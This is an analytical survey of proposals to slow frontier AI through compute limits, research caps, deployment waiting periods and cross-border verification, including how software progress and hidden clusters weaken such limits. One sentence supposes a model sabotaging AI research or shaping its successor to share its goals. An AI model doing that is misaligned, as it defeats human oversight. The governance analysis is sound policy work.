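The simplest rule would prohibit pretraining above a compute limit. Inspectors could check a developer's estimate of a run's FLOP against the number of chips and the length of the run. The rule would stop companies from producing larger base models, but not from doing post-training or searching for better methods. Companies could also relabel the last part of a pretraining run as post-training.

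A limit on every computation that changes a model's weights would remove the reason to relabel runs. Inspectors could still measure the computation in FLOP, but they would have many more jobs to check. They would also have to add up successive runs on the same model, because otherwise a developer could split one large run into several small ones.

The strictest prohibition would halt all improvement of frontier models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes this among four options for slowing American developers. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. An auditor would only have to confirm that they were doing nothing else, so the government could start with little preparation. Lifland and colleagues see the halt as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow some training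 to resume.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes limits on both kinds of training. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft |
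|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the monitored range, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

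Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses but give a reason for each. They chose 10²² FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident. Reaching that limit would take a week at full speed on sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft allows clusters of up to this size outside monitored facilities. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a secret run impractical. But it could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in six months, so the cap on cluster size does less to enforce that limit.

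The main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. According to the draft, models below the limit should be safe with the methods of the time, and the limit is meant to leave a margin for better methods. The lower limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall the released copies, but they could prohibit large modifications to them.

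### Restricting research by subject

Because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on four subjects:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train powerful models outside monitored facilities or to evade the compute limits
- better designs for AI chips
- better ways to manufacture them

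The technical body would decide which of this work could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Restricting AI research would close the largest gap in a compute limit, but the boundary is hard to draw. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 named two kinds of experiment, and any biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was one of them. However, whether research falls under the first subject on MIRI's list depends on how much a method improves AI, which researchers often learn only by testing it. A technique developed for a permitted application might also turn out to work for general models.

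Restrictions on research give inspectors no quantity to measure, so they would have to interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers and look for unapproved techniques in monitored runs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Whether the US constitution permits this is still unresolved. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only because they see no other way to stop superintelligence.

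### Where to set the number

Several other proposals set much higher compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Besides MIRI's draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column of the table assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

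| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |

The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10²⁴ would prohibit new models on the scale of gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Many companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence would need an exemption or have to make do with existing models. A limit of 10²⁵ would still prohibit new models on the scale of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed Grok 4 and every other model in Epoch AI's public estimates.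 It would restrict the largest developers today only if they have kept increasing their compute at the usual rate since Grok 4, in which case they would have passed 10²⁷ around the end of 2025.

A high limit is risky because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, a prohibition above 10²⁷ would still allow dangerous models to be trained. A low limit gives more protection, but more people have enough hardware to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 H100s or more, unless the operator deliberately hides them, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in a month but would need almost 80 years to break a limit of 10²⁷. The lower limit therefore requires much more intrusive inspection.

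*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and Aguirre's proposal partly offset their high limits on total training compute by also limiting processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. At 10¹⁹, a run would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is stricter than its limit on total compute. Aguirre's speed limit is not much of an obstacle, because the same run would take about four months at 10²⁰.

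The case for a low limit is stronger if governments can easily raise it later, because products delayed by the limit can still be built, but a dangerous model may be impossible to withdraw. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting change, even if the other had concluded that the limit was too high.

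### Limiting the compute spent on AI research

Scher and colleagues focused on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control their use as well. Such models may now exist. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A treaty that stopped only large training runs would still let developers use these models to find better methods.

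Some newer proposals therefore limit the share of a company's compute that it can use to improve AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. A cap below 64% would force the company to move some compute from improving capabilities to other uses. It could still train a large model by saving its allowance for one run, so a cap slows development without prohibiting any particular model.

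Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they have no crisp definition. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even when companies have reason to cheat. The earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues partly avoids the problem. It would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. An auditor would then check whether the work had been published, not judge its purpose, and a company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would be giving it to its rivals.

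How much a cap would slow progress depends on how much research needs compute as well as good ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have increased its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that less than half of the acceleration is therefore due to AI itself. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

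(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a company cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of the total and kept its labour the same, its progress would slow to about (15/64)^0.45, or 52%, of its former speed. The slowdown could be larger, because AI systems supply some of the labour and the cap would cover the compute they use.

A rule that only required more safety research might not delay new AI capabilities. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company can take the extra compute from its customers and develop new capabilities on the same dates as before. Moving compute from customers to safety research early still cuts the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities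 research. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it provides little evidence about a long moratorium.

### Delaying the use of new models

A waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, like the one Anthropic has adopted, targets recursive self-improvement directly. Amodei's proposed law would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months. They add that a wait delays when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its own goals.

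Developers could keep training models and doing research with older ones during the wait. A company might also release its new model to customers, who could use it for the research the developer had to postpone, unless the rule also covered customers. Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so regulators would have to stop developers from advancing through a series of small improvements.

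The length of a waiting period is easy to measure because it runs from the end of training, but it is harder to establish whether a company has kept to it. Lifland (2026) objects in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could use the new model on chips that nobody was monitoring. A waiting period would therefore need much the same accounts of compute use as a cap on research compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally have both, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more effect later.

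### Prohibiting a capability or a level of risk

Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to prohibit dangerous models directly, but they rejected this because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time tests revealed a violation, the developer would already have the model, and a thief or a disobedient employee could copy it. A capability limit works better as a condition for continuing a training run. Developers could test the model at intervals and stop if it came close to the limit.

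Regulators would also need an agreed test of capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some questions kept secret so that developers cannot train for the test. Even a well-designed combined score might miss a model that was mediocre at most tasks but exceptional at a single dangerous one.

The last option Lifland and colleagues discuss is to limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might allow no more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company could then choose how to comply, for instance by using less efficient but safer algorithms. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle, but also the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse, because the estimates are subjective. The 1% limit is less strict than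 it sounds, since a 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the next generation of models required better security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

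The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The reassignment may matter more than the delay if these staff stay on safety work, because it takes skilled people away from capabilities research.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a false claim. Outsiders would struggle to settle the question even with full access to the company's computers, because logs record when a run began but not when it would otherwise have begun. An agreement that prohibited runs before a set date would avoid this problem.

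Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that a six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, because a company can give up an important commercial advantage without much delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. During the six weeks, researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare a more efficient run for January.

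### How much time each measure might gain

The project also estimated the effect of waiting periods. In the table, AI research is fully automated when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The superintelligence figures come from a separate run of the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The figure for the cap is Larsen and Dean's (2026) rough estimate of the delay to an "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress they expect once AI takes over AI research.

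| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: 2 weeks<br>Nearly all white-collar work: 4 weeks<br>Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: 2 months<br>Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months<br>Superintelligence: 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
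| 15% cap on capabilities research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion: 1 year |

The first row covers a single event, while the others assume a standing rule, so the differences between them partly reflect repetition. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only "as an experiment", although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. Gould and Bostock explain that even long waits gain little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he wants for safety research.

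The estimates suggest that a moratorium limited to pretraining would be weak, at least in its first weeks, if research continued. They do not show what would happen over several years, when developers might run out of ways to improve old base models.

All of these figures come from one group's view of how AI will develop. The project expects full automation of AI research in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the preferred method, which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers, measures how quickly that gain doubles, and extends the trend until AI can replace them. The 60- to 90-day estimates also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland describes both estimates as highly uncertain medians of wide ranges.

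The forecast is also sensitive to assumptions about research judgement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model in which AI improves more slowly at recognising which results will be valuable in real use. The model predicts that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029, or in June 2027 with the AI Futures Project's faster rate of improvement. That single assumption moves the date by 20 months, far more than any of the waiting periods would.

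## How software progress weakens a limit on computing power

A limit on training compute prevents a dangerous model only while training that model takes more compute than the limit allows. Researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so a limit that is strict when governments sign an agreement may be loose a few years later. A prohibited training run also needs to succeed only once, because it produces a file that can be copied, whereas every human clone would need new eggs and another pregnancy.

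### Copying and open weights

Peter Barnett of MIRI writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. A government that failed to stop a training run would have to watch much smaller clusters in many more places.

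Deleting the model would not solve the problem. During training, developers spread copies of the weights over many chips and regularly save earlier versions, and somebody could take a copy at any point. A country that had erased every copy could not prove it to its rivals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and open-weight models are close behind the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long they take to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. If this pattern held, governments would have three or four months after a company trained a dangerous model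 before somebody published a similar one. A moratorium would have to start within that time and bind Chinese developers, who publish the best open models.

### Better methods and better data

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, calculates from such comparisons that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. A better method doesn't require a factory or power supply, so once a company publishes it, or an employee takes it to a competitor, other developers need less compute too.

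Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Several older figures collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, including Amodei's 2025 guess, cluster around three- or fourfold. Studies of newer models tend to give higher numbers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median gain of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least compute. It forecasts a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess, which also covers post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

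Ho considers all of this evidence shaky. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and developers can prepare models for the tests researchers use to compare them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. The comparison does show that two companies can need very different amounts of compute for similar performance at about the same time. A limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have prohibited Grok 4 and allowed GPT-5.

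Even by the lower estimates of algorithmic progress, a compute limit would leave a large part of AI progress unrestricted. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from spending more on it and threefold from better algorithms, for total growth of about 11-fold a year. Measured in doublings, algorithms supply 45% of this growth, or 58% if their yearly gain is sixfold, as a newer estimate suggests.

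### How much of the gain depends on scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. These improvements and others from the literature explained a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

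Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. They extended these trends to the much larger runs of 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

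If some of the gain from better software comes only with larger runs, a moratorium would slow the software progress that weakens its limit. Researchers measured the fast yearly gains while runs were growing, and developers who had to keep their runs small would miss the extra gain that comes with size. From these results, Ho derives a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. For very small models, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a yearly gain of 1.6-fold, or about 2.2-fold with better data. The evidence for small models comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of fixed size to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest began only in 2024, but Gundlach spreads its total gain of about 30-fold over the years since 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model on which the contest is based.

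Ho agrees that scale matters but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 rest on extending a trend 100,000-fold. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data. Models had improved in the year before Ho wrote, although training compute had grown little, which suggests that better data can raise capability without larger runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical study of efficiency gains, had too little data to test for an effect of scale. Software progress might continue at the slower rate under a moratorium, but designing an agreement that depended on this would be risky.

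### How long a limit would last

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that governments set the limit at 10²⁴. The capability comes within the limit once the requirement has fallen 100-fold. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* every year, this takes

log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log *g* = 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

By then a developer could train the model lawfully, or at least with an inspector's approval. Secret training becomes practical somewhat later. A 16-H100 cluster, which MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and the last column of the table gives the time until that would be enough to train the model.

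| Yearly gain | Basis | Years until the capability needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Scenario: governments restrict research | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 2.2-fold | Ho's calculation from Gundlach and colleagues | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 3-fold | Scenario: close to the older estimates | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | Scenario, and Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 2.7 |
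| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The scenarios are assumptions, not forecasts. Ho's estimate of tenfold a year is probably the best current estimate of the overall rate, because it draws on most of the others and includes post-training. At that rate the limit would last two years, but the 80% range runs from 14 months to more than six and a half years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. That rate falls between the threefold and tenfold scenarios, and the limit would last two and a half years.

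The computing power that the capability needs today is as uncertain as the rate of software progress. If it needs 10²⁷ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, the limit lasts one year longer if software efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about two years longer if it improves threefold. If it needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit ends earlier by the same amounts.

### Gains outside pretraining

Post-training can improve a model a great deal for little compute. Ho cites an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. For early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of its research, notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor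 GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A limit that covers post-training, as MIRI's does, would count this work, but the work might use far less compute than the limit allows.

Computation at the time of use is harder to cover because it is not part of training. A user can let a model think for longer or run many copies, and the compute this requires is also falling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the compute a model needs for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of such computation might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That protection would weaken as the compute required fell.

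Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. Developers usually count only the small model's compute, so a distilled model can appear to comply with a limit even though it depends on a training run far above that limit. Today's largest models would remain available for distillation under a moratorium. But distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities and does not take a developer beyond the larger model's abilities. It therefore poses the greatest risk if a company has trained a dangerous model before the moratorium starts.

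### Training across many sites, and better chips

A cap on the size of unmonitored clusters relies on large runs needing large clusters. Distributed training reduces that need by splitting a run between sites that exchange data over the internet. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that a group pretrained over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another. Frontier companies also publish research on efficient distributed training.

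Five clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and would have cost about $2.5 million in 2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 500 clusters and about $250 million. Slow connections would raise both costs, but many companies could afford the smaller sum and many states the larger. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or further reducing the permitted cluster size. Internet providers could look for the traffic between sites, though a skilled operator might disguise it.

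Better chips make each operation cheaper, though they do not change how many operations a run takes. Gundlach estimates that the cost of an operation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, or 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power of a $500,000 cluster would cost about $75,000 four years later. Chips are also becoming more powerful. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. A cap on the number of chips would quickly go out of date, so MIRI's draft counts H100 equivalents instead. New chips barred from large runs would also add to the compute overhang, the capacity that builds up during a pause.

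### AI systems that do AI research

All of these estimates describe a time when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), however, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how analysts treat the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

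If efficiency gains sped up in proportion, a tenfold yearly gain would become a hundredfold one, and the limit in the example would last one year instead of two. If they sped up by a factor of 1.4, the limit would last about 17 months. These figures are only illustrative, because METR measured capability rather than efficiency, and Anthropic could run experiments that a moratorium might prohibit.

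The larger worry is an acceleration that sustains itself. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed number of people and chips, roughly the situation under a moratorium that froze hardware but allowed research. Better efficiency gives the same chips more automated research labour, but each new discovery is harder to make. The outcome depends largely on a ratio:

yearly growth in efficiency ÷ yearly growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

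Both rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold growth a year. When the ratio is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough labour for the next doubling. Below 1, progress slows. AI must also learn new research tasks fast enough, or the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share ranged from zero in the simulations with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in those with the fastest.

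Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, which a moratorium would restrict. Ho thinks this shortage would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. In that case, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²¹, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft starts monitoring, and no realistic procedure could revise a limit fast enough.

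### The argument of *The Closing Window*

Barnett concluded in August 2026 that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper lists 15 developments that could cause this and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it. Four are reversible, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training. Five would be almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need far less training compute, and the development, release, and independent spread of dangerous models.

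Governments would not know when they had missed the last chance for a halt, because nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until a company trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, with measures that would make a later halt possible without imposing one now. This reasoning is strongest for methods and weights, because no government can take them back once they have spread. It is weaker for political obstacles, because a government that refuses to cooperate can change its position under a new leader or after a serious accident.

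Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. METR's findings, published three months later, make it harder to claim that no existing model meets this definition. If one does, governments would also have to monitor how people use models, including on small clusters, and Barnett thinks containment at that stage may be prohibitively difficult. By this strict standard, it may already be too late to start a moratorium before catastrophically dangerous models exist, although a moratorium could still delay more dangerous ones.

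### Lowering the limit

To keep its original safety margin, a limit would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² within two years, so the prohibition in MIRI's draft would then start at the threshold where monitoring used to start. Universities and small companies would lose the right to do work that was lawful when they bought their equipment, and inspectors would have many more sites to check. Lowering the limit would not affect existing models.

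*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to update its compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. The panel would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous record. Because such tests are imprecise, the paper also recommends a substantial safety margin. But by the time a model broke the record, somebody would already have the more efficient method, and a developer who expected a stricter limit would have reason to hide that method.

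### Restricting research

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. In the example, slowing the yearly gain from tenfold to 1.5-fold would make the limit last more than 11 years instead of 2. Nobody has shown that restrictions could slow progress that much. Speedrun contestants have made their roughly 30-fold gain since 2024 on eight H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. Restrictions that apply only to people would also do little if AI systems carried out the research, and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance whether people or AI systems did the work.

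Much of the harm from banning efficiency research would fall on open science. The NanoGPT speedrun exists to make training more efficient, so a rule like MIRI's would probably prohibit it. Gundlach could measure progress only because every record in the contest comes with its method and training data. Governments that banned such work would lose some of the best public evidence for deciding how far to lower the limit. The same conflict has already appeared on a smaller scale. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other developers, but the redactions also prevented outsiders from checking METR's conclusions.

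Governments might also restrict the publication of weights. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open models in 2026 and declined to impose one. It also describes people using open AI, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. An agreement could exempt small models like these, but a limit that fell every year would keep getting closer to covering them.

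### Tracking chips

Tracking chips gives governments a chance of finding the hardware used for prohibited runs as those runs get smaller, though it does not slow software progress. Barnett recommends that governments locate existing stockpiles, act against smuggling and require new chips to work only if they report their location. Barnett also recommends discouraging direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

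Barnett considers the burden of such measures relatively small, which is probably true for a company that already rents its computing power. A university that now owns its servers would have to depend on a commercial provider, which could raise prices or refuse certain projects. Mozilla values open AI because communities can own it rather than rent it. Waiting has a drawback too, because governments can track new chips from a handful of factories much more easily than chips that companies have already sold.

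## Monitoring compliance across borders

A government that had stopped its own developers would want evidence that rival countries had stopped theirs. No single method can supply it, so most plans combine several layers of verification, from the factories that make AI chips to people who might know about a secret project.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide compliance monitoring into three tasks for governments: ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, preventing prohibited work at those sites, and finding any large hidden stock of older chips. Most of the eight proposals they compare concentrate on the monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute, because a small site looks much like any other building.

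| Layer | What it can show | What rivals might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many exist and who should have them | Each country's computing capacity | Could start now for new chips, but records of older ones are incomplete |
| Locating sites | Where the largest data centres are | Little that satellites do not already reveal | Works now for large sites |
| Inspecting sites | Whether a site matches its declaration | Equipment, layout and security | Could start once inspectors are trained |
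| Checking computation | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Code, data and customers' activity | Crude methods exist, but better ones need years of work |
| Checking research | Whether known researchers follow the rules | Trade secrets and private messages | Interviews and records now, automated review later |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Sources and methods, if governments share the evidence | Works now, but unpredictably |

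### How small a hidden site could be

The size of site that inspectors must find depends on the compute limit and on how long a violator is willing to wait. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then

time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The power figures in the table assume roughly one kilowatt per chip.

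| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 290 days | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

A violator who could wait a year would need about 80 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 8,000 to reach 10²⁶. A site with 8,000 H100s is close to the size that satellites can find, but 80 would fit in a shipping container, so monitors could not rely on satellites to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

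MIRI's draft agreement assumes that the chips work with less precise numbers, which they process more quickly, and run at half their peak speed. At this faster rate, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 16 chips would reach it in two years rather than five. Cautious inspectors should plan for the shorter times.

Newer chips shrink the site further. The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100 equivalents and gives Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips, as an example of equipment that exceeds the limit. Each of those chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so one rack could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over five months. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. If a new generation did twice as much, a 10 MW site would match 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000, and a search based on power use or waste heat would miss larger runs than before. MIRI would restrict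 research on more efficient chips partly for this reason.

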